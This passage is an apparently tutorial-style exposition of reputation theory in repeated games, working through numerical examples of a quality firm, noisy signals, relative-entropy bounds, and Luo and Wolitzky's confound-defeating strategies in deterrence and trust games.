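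The two rounds assume that all customers have the same conjecture, and the result can fail completely if they do not. Suppose every customer gives the commitment type a probability of 0.001, but each also believes that the rational firm will work hard until her own period and shirk in that period. The customer in period 500 expected 499 high efforts from either type, so she learns nothing about the firm's type from seeing them. She gives high effort in her own period a probability of 0.001 and buys the standard product. If every customer reasons this way, the firm can work hard forever and earn nothing, even though each customer is rational given her own beliefs and they all agree about the prior on the commitment type.

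The limit of nine applies separately to each conjecture. Customers who share a conjecture about the rational firm can buy the standard product at most nine times between them after an unbroken record of high effort. With three conjectures, the total is at most 27 and the bound at δ = 0.99 is about 1.52, which still approaches 2 as the firm becomes more patient. Customers must therefore all give the commitment type at least some fixed positive probability, and their conjectures about the rational type must not be too dispersed. A fixed number of different conjectures does not harm a sufficiently patient firm, though a new one in every period can. This requirement seems modest if customers read the same reviews, but more doubtful if each has her own theory of when the firm will switch to low effort.

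The bound applies to the firm's actual earnings only if the firm also predicts its customers correctly. If it wrongly believes that customers will forgive an occasional lapse, it may shirk, expecting to earn more than 1.83, and end up with less.

### Payoffs are pinned down, behaviour is not

The theorem guarantees a patient firm a payoff of nearly 2, but the firm need not work hard nearly all the time. Li and Pei (2021), in *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games*, determine how often a patient player can take the Stackelberg action in equilibrium. They measure this by the action's discounted frequency, which weights each period the same way the average discounted payoff does. In the firm's game, the frequency of high effort can be anything from one third to 1.

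The lower limit comes from two constraints. Customers must best respond, so they buy the customised product only when high effort is at least as likely as low effort. The firm must also earn 2 on average, because it could get about that much by always working hard. In a period when it mixes evenly and the customer buys the customised product, it earns 2.5. In a period with low effort and the standard product, it earns 1. If a share s of the periods is of the first kind, the firm earns 2 when

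2.5s + (1 − s) = 2,

which makes s two thirds. The firm works hard in half of those periods, or one third of the total.

The firm does equally well at both ends of this range, but its customers do better when it always works hard. Each customer then gets 3, compared with an average of about 1.33 at the lower limit, where customers average 1.5 in two thirds of the periods and 1 in the rest. Reputation rules out the equilibria that are bad for the firm, but it leaves some that are nearly as bad for customers as permanent low effort.

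In Li and Pei's equilibrium with little effort, the rational firm starts by mixing, with high effort slightly more likely than low, while customers buy the customised product. The firm soon chooses low effort, which reveals that it is rational. Customers then track its average payoff. When profitable shirking raises the average above 2, a period of low effort and standard purchases brings it back down. The firm is willing to mix because it earns 2 however its random choices turn out, and any other deviation would reduce its payoff to 1. It gives up its reputation early only because the continuation is worth as much to it as the reputation was.

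The range from one third to 1 is the same for every prior strictly between 0 and 1, even when the prior includes any finite number of other commitment types that play pure strategies. For a patient firm, then, neither absolute nor relative weight affects the range. Li and Pei leave out types that play mixed strategies because a rational firm can never fully separate itself from them.

In some other games, reputation determines behaviour. If the commitment outcome gives the long-run player a strictly higher payoff than any other outcome, she can earn nearly that payoff only by taking the Stackelberg action nearly all the time. But in the firm's game, low effort and the customised product give the firm 3, so it can shirk in some periods and still average 2.

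More demanding customers raise the minimum amount of effort. With the subsidy of 0.6 for the standard product, the firm would have to work hard at least 80 percent of the time whenever it wanted to sell the customised one, and the lowest frequency of high effort would rise from one third to two thirds. The same subsidy weakened the payoff bound at δ = 0.99 because it made customers harder to convince. These effects are consistent because the frequencies describe a very patient firm, for which the payoff lost in convincing customers is negligible. Li and Pei find a similar effect in entry deterrence, where a small subsidy to entrants raises the lowest frequency with which the incumbent fights. If the subsidy is large enough to make entry worthwhile even when a fight is certain, the incumbent never fights.

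To test these limits, an economist would need to know only two things about the stage game: how likely high effort must be before customers buy the customised product, and how the cost of effort compares with the firm's gain from selling that product. The limits apply to the expected frequency of effort, which may differ from the frequency observed for a single firm in a single market. Li and Pei therefore suggest using a chain that operates in many separate markets, where customers in one market cannot see what the firm did in the others. The distribution of effort across the markets would then approximate the firm's mixed strategy.

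## The quality firm with noisy signals: what buyers can infer

The counting proof relied on customers seeing the firm's exact effort. Most customers see something rougher, such as reviews. Suppose now that customers can't see effort, but each period produces a public signal, whichever product the customer buys. The signal is good with probability 0.9 after high effort and 0.3 after low effort. The payoffs in the firm's table become averages over the signals. For example, the customised product is worth 3.5 to the customer after a good signal and −1.5 after a bad one, which averages 3 under high effort and 0 under low effort. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) sets up the customer's payoffs this way so that using the product tells her no more about the firm's effort than the signal tells everyone.

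### What noise costs a firm known to be rational

When customers could see the firm's effort, a patient firm could earn 2 even without a commitment type. It kept working because customers would stop trusting it after a lapse, so they never had to carry out that threat. With noise, a firm that works hard still gets a bad signal one time in ten. Customers have to respond to bad signals, or the firm would have no reason to work, so they sometimes punish a firm that has done nothing wrong.

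Let p and q be the chances of a good signal after high and low effort, and let V be the firm's highest equilibrium payoff. Let G and B be its average payoffs from the next period on, after a good and a bad signal. Low effort gains the firm 1 today but makes a good signal less likely by p − q. The firm therefore works hard only if

δ(p − q)(G − B) ≥ 1 − δ.

G can be at most V, so B must fall short of V by at least (1 − δ)/(δ(p − q)). A firm that works hard and sells the customised product gets 2 today and suffers this shortfall with probability 1 − p. Its average payoff is at most

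2(1 − δ) + δV − (1 − δ)(1 − p)/(p − q).

V cannot exceed this amount, which means that

V ≤ 2 − (1 − p)/(p − q).

With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the cap is about 1.83. (If the formula gives less than 1, the cap is 1.) Cripps and colleagues describe a simple equilibrium that reaches the cap. In every period, the firm chooses high or low effort with equal probability, which leaves customers indifferent. They always buy the customised product after a good signal, but after a bad one they buy it only about 16 percent of the time if δ is 0.99. This difference is just enough to compensate the firm for high effort.

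More noise can make trust impossible. If the probabilities are two thirds and one third, the cap is 1. Mailath and Samuelson report that the only sequential equilibrium outcome is then low effort and the standard product in every period, however patient the firm is.

### The bound with imperfect observation

The prior here again includes a type that always works hard. Levine and Fudenberg extended their payoff bound to noisy signals in *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* (1992). Customers who watch a firm imitate the commitment type eventually learn to predict its signals, but they may not learn its strategy, because another strategy might produce the same signals. The new bound therefore depends on every response that customers could still justify once they can predict the signals correctly.

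A 0-confirmed best response to a strategy is a best response to some strategy that observers cannot distinguish from it, because both produce exactly the same distribution of signals given the short-run player's own play. An η-confirmed best response allows the two distributions to differ by up to η. As δ approaches 1, the lower bound on the long-run player's equilibrium payoff approaches what the committed strategy earns against the 0-confirmed best response that is worst for the long-run player.

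Mailath and Samuelson illustrate the problem with a purchase game. A customer first decides whether to buy. If she does not, both sides get 0. If she buys, high effort gives each side 1, while low effort gives the firm 2 and the customer −1. The firm would like to commit to high effort and earn 1. But not buying is a best response to low effort, and when nobody buys, customers cannot tell a firm that would have exerted high effort from one that would not. Not buying is therefore a 0-confirmed best response to high effort, and the lower bound on the firm's payoff is 0. This bound is tight, because even with the commitment type in the prior there is a sequential equilibrium in which the firm earns 0.

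The noisy version of the quality firm avoids this problem because signals arrive whichever product the customer buys, and only constant high effort produces good signals 90 percent of the time. The customised product is therefore the only 0-confirmed best response to high effort, and a patient firm is again guaranteed a payoff of nearly 2. For generic payoffs, the 1992 upper and lower bounds both converge to the Stackelberg payoff when outcomes identify the long-run player's strategy. This Stackelberg payoff allows mixed strategies, so it is 2.5 in the firm's game, and the lower bound converges to 2.5 only if the prior includes suitable mixing types.

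### Counting forecasting errors

When customers saw effort, each sceptical purchase from a hard-working firm at least doubled the belief in the commitment type. With noise, the firm may work hard and still get a bad signal, which lowers that belief. No fixed number of sceptical customers is therefore certain to be enough to convince later ones, but the expected number of sceptical customers is still bounded. The 1992 proof of this used difficult results about martingales. Gossner (2011), in *Simple bounds on the value of a reputation*, gave a shorter proof based on relative entropy.

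Suppose that signals follow a distribution P and that somebody forecasts them with a distribution F. The relative entropy of the forecast is

d(P‖F) = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/F(y)),

where the sum runs over the possible signals y and log is the natural logarithm. It is zero if the forecast is correct and positive otherwise. It measures how quickly, on average, evidence builds up against F when P is true.

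Let μ be the prior probability of the commitment type, and suppose the firm works hard in every period. The probability customers assign to any sequence of signals is a weighted average of its probabilities under the firm's possible types. The commitment type has weight μ, and its forecast is correct for a hard-working firm, so customers give every sequence at least μ times its true probability. The logarithm of the ratio of true to forecast probability is therefore at most −log μ. The relative entropy of the whole forecast is the expected value of this logarithm, so it is also at most −log μ, however long the sequence is.

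The chain rule for relative entropy splits the relative entropy of the forecast for a whole sequence into a sum of expected relative entropies, one for each forecast that customers make in a period given the signals so far. These expected errors therefore sum to at most −log μ, even over an infinite future.

Pinsker's inequality turns this into a number of periods. If a forecast gets the probability of some signal wrong by more than η, its relative entropy is more than η²/2. The expected number of periods with such an error is therefore less than

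−2 log μ / η².

With a prior of 0.01 and η = 0.1, the bound is about 921. Luo and Wolitzky use this form of the bound, which is looser than necessary. The signal probabilities must add up to 1, so an error on one signal implies errors of the same total size on the others. Including those errors would reduce the bound to about 230.

Even 921 bad forecasts reduce a patient firm's average payoff very little. Whenever they occur, each period has a weight of at most 1 − δ in that average, so their expected total weight is at most 921(1 − δ). This is about 9 percent when δ is 0.9999 and less than 1 percent when it is 0.99999. If customers instead made a large error in every tenth period forever, patience would not help, because a tenth of the firm's periods would always be bad.

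For the firm's own game, the relative entropies give a tighter limit. A customer buys the standard product only if she thinks high effort is at most 50 percent likely. She then expects a good signal with a probability of at most 0.6, when the true probability is 0.9. The relative entropy of such a forecast is at least 0.226. With a prior of 0.001, −log μ is about 6.9, so the expected number of standard purchases is at most 6.9/0.226, or about 30.5. Always working hard earns the firm at least

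2(1 − 30.5(1 − δ)).

The table compares three levels of noise, with a prior of 0.001 on the commitment type.

| Chance of a good signal after high and low effort | Highest payoff if everyone knows the firm is rational | Limit on expected standard purchases | Guaranteed payoff at δ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers see effort exactly | 2 | 9 | 1.98 |
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 1.83 | 30.5 | 1.94 |
| 2/3 and 1/3 | 1 | 122 | 1.76 |

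Noise weakens the guarantee because customers take longer to convince. But as Mailath and Samuelson point out, noise reduces even more what the firm could earn without the commitment type. When effort was visible, the commitment type removed bad equilibria and left the firm with a payoff it could also have earned without that type. In the two noisy cases, the commitment type guarantees the firm more than it could earn in any equilibrium if everyone knew the firm was rational.

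The bound still depends on the prior only through the probability of the commitment type. Suppose that a rival type works hard 45 percent of the time and is a hundred times as likely as the commitment type. If the firm always works hard, each signal raises the log odds of the commitment type against the rival by 0.265 on average, so the two types become equally likely after about 17 periods. The rival's higher prior probability therefore only delays the firm in building its reputation.

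A type that mixes can be more valuable to imitate, but buyers take longer to recognise it. A firm known to work hard two thirds of the time would earn 2⅓. Its signals are good 70 percent of the time, which is much closer than for a type that always works hard to the 60 percent at which customers stop buying the customised product. With a prior of 0.001 on the mixing type, the limit on standard purchases is about 320. At δ = 0.999, imitating this type guarantees the firm only 1.69, less than the 1.94 from imitating a type that always works hard. At δ = 0.9999, imitating the mixing type guarantees more, 2.27 compared with 1.99.

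### Why the reputation wears out

The guarantee applies to the firm's average payoff from the start of the game. Cripps and colleagues studied customers' later beliefs and proved that, in every Nash equilibrium, customers facing a rational firm eventually become almost certain that it is rational. They assume that every signal is possible after every action (full support) and that enough signals would reveal any fixed mixture of effort. They also assume that customers have a single best response to the commitment type, and that this pair of actions is not a Nash equilibrium of the stage game. The type that always works hard meets the last two conditions.

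To see why, suppose buyers stayed unsure of the firm's type. Their beliefs would eventually settle down, and one more signal would hardly move them. Beliefs can settle at an intermediate level only if both types produce nearly the same signals, so the rational firm must be working hard almost all the time. But if the next signal hardly matters, the firm can gain 1 by shirking and lose almost nothing. It would therefore shirk, and buyers would gradually learn its type from the signals.

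Learning can be very slow. If the rational firm shirks 5 percent of the time, as customers expect, its signals are good 87 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for the commitment type. Customers' odds that the firm is the commitment type then take about 500 periods, on average, to fall by a factor of ten.

When customers saw effort exactly, both types could work hard forever, because a single lapse would have exposed the rational firm and ended customers' trust. With noisy signals, a single lapse no longer exposes the rational firm, so it cannot match the other type's behavior forever unless that type mixes exactly evenly. In that case customers have two best responses, and the rational firm can also mix evenly forever, as it did in the equilibrium that reached the cap of 1.83.

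Behaviour changes along with beliefs. Cripps and colleagues show that play eventually approaches a Nash equilibrium of the game in which everyone knows the firm is rational. With signal probabilities of two thirds and one third, the firm ends up exerting low effort and buyers end up choosing the standard product, even if the firm was patient enough at the start to be sure of a payoff of 1.76.

The two results are compatible because they take different limits. The payoff bound applies as the firm becomes more patient with the prior fixed, while the result about beliefs applies as time passes with both the prior and the firm's patience fixed. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 and δ = 0.999, the firm's guarantee for the rest of the game stays above 1.83 until the belief in the commitment type falls below about one in 150 million. With the 5 percent shirking described above, a belief that starts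 at one in a thousand would take roughly 2,600 periods to fall that far. By then, the periods already played account for more than 90 percent of the weight in the firm's discounted payoff.

The distant future matters little to the firm's payoff at the start, but Cripps and colleagues note that it may matter to analysts who do not know how old a relationship is and to social planners who care about customers far in the future. They suggest that a model of lasting reputations needs some way to renew customers' uncertainty, for example by letting the firm's type change occasionally.

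### Customers with the wrong idea of commitment

So far customers have known what signals the commitment type would produce. *The fragility of reputation effects* (Vong 2026) examines what happens if they are wrong. Suppose the commitment type always works hard and so produces good signals 90 percent of the time, but customers believe its rate is 91 percent. They are right about the signals the rational firm would produce. No strategy can produce good signals more than 90 percent of the time, so the rational firm cannot generate the record customers expect from a committed firm.

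Vong proves that the reputation effect then disappears, however small the error. A patient firm would earn no more than if everyone knew it was rational, so its payoff would fall from nearly 2 to at most 1.83. Vong first shows that customers soon stop believing that the firm is the commitment type, because the rational firm's strategy fits the record better. Even if the firm always works hard and customers expect it to, the odds on the commitment type fall by a factor of ten about every 3,900 periods, which is quick for a sufficiently patient firm. Customers then respond almost optimally to the rational firm's actual strategy, averaged over time, from which Vong concludes that the cap for a known rational firm applies.

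For small errors, that conclusion conflicts with the relative-entropy argument. Suppose the firm always works hard. Whenever a customer buys the standard product, the signal raises the logarithm of the belief in the commitment type by at least 0.225 on average. In any other period, this logarithm falls by at most 0.0006 on average, because a forecast of 91 percent is so close to the truth. The belief cannot exceed 1, so in the long run customers can buy the standard product in at most about one period in 380. A very patient firm could earn about 1.995 by always working hard, so no Nash equilibrium could hold it to 1.83.

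The gap seems to be in the step from average behaviour to the cap. The cap was derived assuming that the payoff after a good signal could never exceed V. With a commitment type in the prior, a long run of good signals can restore the firm's reputation and lift its later payoff above V. Such runs are too rare to affect the average, but the prospect of them can still give the firm a reason to work.

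Mailath and Samuelson describe a related result, due to Hu, in which a mismatch lowers the firm's guaranteed payoff gradually. Customers see effort exactly but also receive news about the firm's type that the firm cannot influence, so a rational firm cannot reproduce the commitment type's full record. If the news is right 60 percent of the time, a very patient firm is still guaranteed a payoff of about 1.77. Once the news is right more than about 70 percent of the time, the bound is below the firm's minmax payoff of 1, so it adds nothing. Large errors about the commitment type could similarly weaken the guarantee in Vong's model. If customers expected good signals 99 percent of the time, the relative-entropy argument would guarantee the firm only 0.72, which is less than its minmax payoff and does not conflict with Vong's cap.

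Vong's converse avoids this difficulty. If the firm has a strategy that produces the signals customers expect from the commitment type, a patient firm can secure the commitment payoff of that strategy. Suppose that the commitment type works hard 60 percent of the time, which makes 66 percent of its signals good, but customers expect 69 percent. The firm could produce 69 percent good signals by working hard 65 percent of the time. It can therefore build a reputation as if the commitment type worked hard 65 percent of the time, which guarantees it a payoff of nearly 2.35 instead of 2.4.

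### Customers who do not know what the signals mean

Customers may also be unsure how signals relate to actions. Deb and Ishii (2025), in *Reputation building under uncertain monitoring*, give the example of environmental labels, some of which are strict certifications while others are worthless. The firm knows which kind it has, but its customers do not.

The simplest model has two states, g and b, which affect both the signals and the customers' payoffs. In state b, good behaviour by the seller produces the same signals as bad behaviour in state g. Customers refuse to buy if they think there is less than a two-thirds chance that the state is b and the seller is behaving well. If customers knew the state was b, a patient seller could secure a payoff of nearly 1 by imitating a type that always behaves well.

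When customers do not know the state, a seller who behaves well in state b looks exactly like a rational seller who behaves badly in state g. Every signal multiplies the probabilities of these two explanations by the same number, so their ratio never changes, and the outcome depends on that ratio. If the states are equally likely and the prior on the commitment type is below 40 percent, there is an equilibrium in which the rational seller always behaves badly and nobody ever buys. The seller's payoff is then 0 in both states, however patient the seller is. Customers have no false beliefs to correct in this equilibrium, and they may forecast the signals perfectly.

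Adding more types that repeat the same behaviour in every period does not solve the problem. In a variant of the example, Deb and Ishii show that for any countable collection of such types, the prior can include a mirror-image type for each good one, which produces the same signals in state g as the good type does in state b. If each mirror image in state g is more than 1.5 times as likely as its good counterpart in state b, customers never buy, and the seller earns 0 in state b instead of nearly 4/3.

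The seller needs a way to reveal the state. Deb and Ishii assume that, for any two states, the seller has an action in each that produces signals no behaviour could produce in the other. This action may be costly and need not be the one the seller wants a reputation for, so they construct commitment types that alternate between signalling the state and collecting the benefits of good behaviour. With two states, each round begins with two periods of signalling. The collecting phase that follows lasts one period in the first round and grows by one period each round. After 100 rounds, the type has spent 200 periods signalling and 5,050 collecting.

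A patient seller loses almost nothing by imitating such a type, because signalling takes up a shrinking share of the time. But the signalling never stops, so customers keep receiving evidence about the state. By Gossner's argument, they eventually predict the signals well, and because the signalling continues, they also learn what those signals mean. If the prior includes suitable types of this kind, a sufficiently patient seller is guaranteed nearly the Stackelberg payoff in each state, whatever other types the prior includes.

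Signalling only at the beginning may not be enough. If one action revealed the state with certainty, a type that took it once and then behaved well forever would rule out the bad equilibrium. With noisy signals, customers never become certain of the state, and later signals may make them doubt it again. Deb and Ishii construct priors for which reputation still fails when every commitment type eventually stops signalling.

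Customers may find it hard to imagine a firm that follows such a precise calendar, and the theorem does not help if they give that firm zero probability. Deb and Ishii note that simpler types would also work if a public random draw determined each period whether the type signals or collects. A firm that submits to independent inspections on random dates is a more familiar idea, and customers might well give it positive probability.

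## Deterrence with private detection: when a record fits more than one strategy

Deb and Ishii's customers saw signals without knowing what they meant. A similar problem arises when everyone sees what the long-run player did, but not what she was responding to. A country that often goes to war may be punishing attackers, or it may be attacking at random. An opponent who expects a fight whatever he does has no reason to hold back. Luo and Wolitzky quote Schelling on this point: "any coercive threat requires corresponding assurances".

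### The deterrence game

In Luo and Wolitzky's game, a long-run defender faces a new short-run opponent each period. The opponent cooperates or defects. The defender does not see his choice, but she gets a private signal, c for cooperation or d for defection, which is right with probability p. She then accommodates or fights. Later opponents see whether she fought, but not her signals.

The opponent's payoff depends on both players' actions:

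| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Defender accommodates | 1 | 1 + g |
| Defender fights | −l | 0 |

The defender's payoff depends on her action and her signal:

| | Signal c | Signal d |
|---|---|---|
| Defender accommodates | 1 | y |
| Defender fights | x | 0 |

Here g and l are positive, and x and y lie between 0 and 1. In a single period, the defender always does better by accommodating, so the opponent defects. The defender then earns 1 − p + py, which is also her minmax payoff.

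Take p = 0.9, g = l = 1 and y = 0.5, and leave x open for now. The minmax payoff is 0.55. By cooperating, the opponent gives up 1 but lowers the chance of signal d from 0.9 to 0.1. A fight costs him 2 whatever he chose. He therefore cooperates if

1.6 × (chance of a fight after d − chance of a fight after c) > 1,

that is, if the defender is more than 62.5 percentage points more likely to fight after d than after c.

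The pure Stackelberg strategy is to accommodate after c and fight after d. The probability of a fight is then 100 percentage points higher after d than after c, so opponents cooperate. The defender earns 0.9 on average, because she earns 1 when the signal is right and 0 when it wrongly leads her to fight. Suppose the prior gives probability 0.001 to a commitment type that always plays this strategy and the rest to the rational type.

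### Two strategies with one record

Against cooperators, a defender who plays the Stackelberg strategy fights in 10 percent of periods, because one signal in ten is wrong. A defender who ignored her signals and fought at random 10 percent of the time would produce every sequence of fights with the same probability, so even a longer record could not distinguish the two strategies. But opponents would defect against the random fighter, because cooperating would not make a fight less likely.

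The same problem arises if opponents defect. The Stackelberg strategy then leads to a fight 90 percent of the time, and so does fighting at random with probability 0.9. Defecting is the best response to random fighting, so it is a 0-confirmed best response to the Stackelberg strategy. The 1992 bound therefore guarantees the defender only what the Stackelberg strategy earns against defectors, which is 1 − p, or 0.1, whereas she could get 0.55 by accommodating every time.

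### Strategies that defeat their confounds

Luo and Wolitzky get a better bound by asking which of these strategies a rational defender would actually use. Consider every strategy that fights 10 percent of the time against cooperators, and let m be the share of all periods in which the defender fights after signal c. To keep the total at 10 percent, she must accommodate after signal d in an equal share of periods. Her payoff is

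(0.9 − m) + xm + ym = 0.9 − m(1 − x − y).

The Stackelberg strategy has m = 0 and earns 0.9. A defender who accommodates 90 percent of the time, regardless of the signal, has m = 0.09 and earns 0.81 + 0.09(x + y). At the other extreme, where m = 0.1, the defender fights only after signals of cooperation.

| Strategy with 10 percent fighting | Chance of a fight after c | Chance of a fight after d | Payoff if x = 0.3 | Payoff if x = 0.7 |
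|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stackelberg | 0 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Random | 1/10 | 1/10 | 0.882 | 0.918 |
| Reversed | 1/9 | 0 | 0.880 | 0.920 |

The Stackelberg strategy is the best of these exactly when x + y is less than 1. Compared with accommodating, fighting lowers the defender's payoff by 1 − x after signal c and by y after signal d. When x + y is less than 1, y is smaller than 1 − x, so a defender who will fight a given number of times does better to fight after d, the signal of defection.

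A strategy is confound-defeating if, against every 0-confirmed best response, it earns strictly more than any other strategy that produces the same distribution of actions. In this game, the condition must hold against defectors as well as cooperators. Against defectors, the Stackelberg strategy earns 0.1, while fighting at random 90 percent of the time earns 0.01 + 0.09(x + y). The Stackelberg strategy is again better exactly when x + y is below 1.

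This comparison of one-period payoffs matters in the repeated game because future opponents see only the defender's actions. If she shifts some fights from one signal to the other without changing the overall chance of a fight, future opponents will treat her the same. A rational defender therefore makes any such shift that raises her current payoff. When x + y is below 1, opponents can rule out that a rational defender is fighting at random.

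Luo and Wolitzky's Proposition 1 covers both cases:

- If x + y < 1, then for any positive prior on the commitment type, the defender's lowest Nash equilibrium payoff is at least p in the limit as δ approaches 1.
- If x + y > 1, then for any δ below 1, every Nash equilibrium payoff approaches the minmax payoff, 1 − p + py, as the prior on the commitment type approaches zero.

A patient defender is sure of nearly 0.9 when x = 0.3, but gets about 0.55 when x = 0.7 and the prior is small. A defender who plays the Stackelberg strategy never fights after a signal of cooperation, so she never earns x. Its value matters only because it affects what opponents think a rational defender would do. x could be high if peaceful neighbours are easier to beat than those mobilised for an attack.

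### From the record to the strategy

The positive half of the proposition is a special case of Luo and Wolitzky's Theorem 1. Let s* be any strategy for the long-run player. Suppose the prior gives positive probability to a type that always plays s*, s* is confound-defeating, and no other commitment type in the prior could produce the same distribution of actions. Then, in the limit as δ approaches 1, the long-run player is guaranteed at least the commitment payoff of s*.

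To prove this, suppose the rational defender plays s* in every period instead of her equilibrium strategy. Gossner's entropy argument limits the expected number of periods in which opponents badly misjudge the chance of a fight. In all other periods they estimate it roughly correctly, though they may still be wrong about which signals lead to fights.

Opponents' beliefs about the commitment types also converge, which is possible only if the types that still have positive probability all predict the same actions. No other commitment type predicts the same actions as s*, so opponents become almost certain that the defender is either rational or the s* type. Luo and Wolitzky prove that, with high probability, this happens by a date that does not depend on δ or on which equilibrium the players are in.

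Suppose that opponents have reached this point and still give the rational type a substantial probability. Their overall forecast is about right, so the rational type's equilibrium strategy must produce about the same distribution of actions as s*. If her strategy still differed noticeably from s*, she could switch to another strategy with exactly the same distribution of actions and a higher current payoff, because s* is confound-defeating. No such improvement can exist in equilibrium, so her strategy must be close to s*. (This step uses a version of the definition that covers strategies with nearly the same distribution as s*, which Luo and Wolitzky prove equivalent to the original.)

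If opponents have instead almost ruled out the rational type, they expect s* because only the commitment type is left. In both cases they best respond to something close to s*, so a defender who plays s* earns about its commitment payoff. The number of exceptional periods does not grow with δ, so a patient defender loses almost nothing in them.

### How long deterrence takes

With one commitment type, we can calculate a bound for the example. When x + y is below 1, a rational defender either never fights after c or always fights after d. Otherwise she could gain by moving a fight from c to d. The same is true of the behavior opponents expect overall, since the commitment type never fights after c and always fights after d.

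An opponent defects only if he thinks a fight is at most 62.5 percentage points more likely after d than after c. He therefore expects either that the defender never fights after c and fights at most 62.5 percent of the time after d, or that she always fights after d and fights at least 37.5 percent of the time after c. Both forecasts are wrong about a defender who plays the Stackelberg strategy, but the error can be small. In the second case, for example, he may expect a fight with probability 0.9375 when the true probability is 0.9.

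The relative entropy of that forecast is about 0.0103. With a prior of 0.001, the errors can add up to at most 6.9, so the expected number of defections is at most about 673. The corresponding limit for the quality firm, with signal probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, was 30.5 standard purchases. Each defection costs the defender 0.8, so the Stackelberg strategy guarantees her at least

0.9 − 0.8 × 673(1 − δ).

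The formula gives about 0.85 when δ is 0.9999 and 0.895 when δ is 0.99999. When δ is 0.999, it gives 0.36, which is less than the minmax payoff.

This bound does not depend on x as long as x + y is below 1. With y at 0.5, raising x from 0.49 to 0.51 would therefore reduce a very patient defender's payoff from about 0.9 to about 0.55 if the prior is small. The drop is sharp because a player in a Nash equilibrium takes every gain, however small. At x = 0.49, fighting at random instead of playing the Stackelberg strategy lowers the defender's payoff against cooperators by only 0.0009 per period. An opponent might well doubt that she would notice such a small loss, and the argument would then give him no reason to cooperate. The theorem is more convincing when x + y is well below 1.

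### Why a patient defender can still fail

When x is 0.7, a rational defender loses less by fighting after a signal of cooperation (c) than after a signal of defection (d). She then never fights after d unless she always fights after c, so she is never more likely to fight after d than after c. Only the commitment type can deter opponents, and they will cooperate only if they believe the defender is that type with a probability of at least 62.5 percent.

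The odds that the defender is the commitment type start at 1 to 999, a probability of 0.1 percent. If she is rational, the expected odds never rise above that starting value. The odds must reach 5 to 3 to deter an opponent, so the chance that they ever do is at most 1 in 1,665. The rational defender can earn at most 0.95 against cooperators and 0.55 against defectors, so no Nash equilibrium gives her more than 0.5503.

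This calculation does not depend on the defender's patience. A patient defender would be willing to fight now to deter opponents later, but opponents know that a rational defender would mainly fight cooperators, so her fights do not make cooperation more attractive.

### A test from optimal transport

With more signals and actions, there are many ways to rearrange a strategy, and checking each would be tedious. Luo and Wolitzky treat the choice as an optimal transport problem. In the classic version, factories have fixed outputs, shops have fixed orders, and a planner decides which factory supplies which shop. Here the frequencies of signals and actions are fixed, and the defender decides which actions to take after which signals. A strategy is confound-defeating if and only if it is the unique best plan, given the frequencies it produces, against every 0-confirmed best response.

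This can be checked without knowing the frequencies. Write u(s, a) for the long-run player's payoff from action a after signal s, and list the signal–action pairs that the strategy uses. The list is strictly cyclically monotone if, for any pairs (s₁, a₁), …, (sₙ, aₙ) taken from it,

u(s₁, a₁) + … + u(sₙ, aₙ) > u(s₁, a₂) + u(s₂, a₃) + … + u(sₙ, a₁),

unless the right-hand side contains the same pairs as the left. In other words, passing the actions around a circle of signals always reduces the total payoff. Luo and Wolitzky prove that a plan is the unique optimum if and only if its list of pairs has this property. The Stackelberg strategy uses the pairs (c, accommodate) and (d, fight), which together give 1 + 0. Swapping the actions gives x + y, so the test is again whether x + y is less than 1. It doesn't matter how often opponents defect, which is convenient because that depends on the equilibrium.

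In many games, an even simpler test is enough. Suppose the payoff is strictly supermodular, meaning that the signals and the actions can each be ordered so that moving to a higher action is always worth more after a higher signal. The deterrence game meets this condition when x + y is below 1, with accommodating as the higher action and c as the higher signal, because accommodating instead of fighting gains the defender 1 − x after c and only y after d.

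When the payoff is strictly supermodular, a strategy is confound-defeating if and only if it is monotone, meaning that any action it might take after a higher signal is at least as high as any action it might take after a lower signal. A strategy that accommodates after c and mixes after d is monotone, but one that mixes after both signals is not, because the defender might fight after c and accommodate after d.

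Monotone strategies also limit how much the defender can earn. If she is rational with high enough probability, no Nash equilibrium gives her much more than the best payoff from committing to a monotone strategy, whatever her discount factor. (For this limit, opponents who are indifferent choose what suits her.) With x = 0.3, the best such strategy never fights after c and fights after 62.5 percent of d signals, just enough to deter. It earns

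0.9 + 0.1 × 0.375 × 0.5,

or about 0.919. A very patient defender with a small prior on the pure Stackelberg type therefore earns between about 0.9 and 0.919 in every Nash equilibrium. If the prior also includes a type that fights after slightly more than 62.5 percent of d signals, the lower end rises to nearly 0.919 too. With x = 0.7, the order of the actions is reversed. Every monotone strategy then invites defection, and the upper limit is 0.55.

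### A chef and the day's catch

The same test settles a trust game that Luo and Wolitzky adapt from Pei. A chef sees each day whether the catch is good or bad, with equal probability, and chooses high or low effort. At the same time, a customer decides whether to trust the restaurant. Customers know how much effort the chef made in the past but not what the fish was like. The chef's payoff comes first:

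| | Good catch, trust | Good catch, no trust | Bad catch, trust | Bad catch, no trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High effort | 1, 2 | −1, 0 | 1 − w, −1 | −1 − z, 0 |
| Low effort | 2, −1 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Customers want only good fish that the chef has cooked carefully. Under the pure Stackelberg strategy, the chef works hard only on good days. Trusting the restaurant is then worth 0.5 to them on average, so they trust it and the chef earns 1.5. A chef who works hard on a random half of all days leaves the same record, but trusting that chef is worth −0.25.

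High effort reduces the chef's payoff by 1 on a good day. On a bad day it reduces it by 1 + w if the customer trusts the restaurant and by 1 + z if not. If w and z are both positive, effort reduces the payoff less on good days, and any positive prior on the Stackelberg type guarantees a patient chef a payoff of nearly 1.5. If both are negative, a rational chef prefers to exert effort on bad days, and the payoff falls towards the minmax level of 0 as the prior shrinks. Both w and z matter because trusting and not trusting are both 0-confirmed best responses. Luo and Wolitzky's results do not cover the case where w and z have opposite signs.

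The catch changes independently from day to day, so customers learn nothing about today's fish from a record of past effort. In *Reputation Effects under Interdependent Values*, Pei (2020) studies firms whose quality never changes. Customers must then judge both the firm's quality and its future effort, and they may take hard work as a sign of low quality. Pei proves that, because of this conflict, a patient firm can earn less than its commitment payoff in some equilibria.

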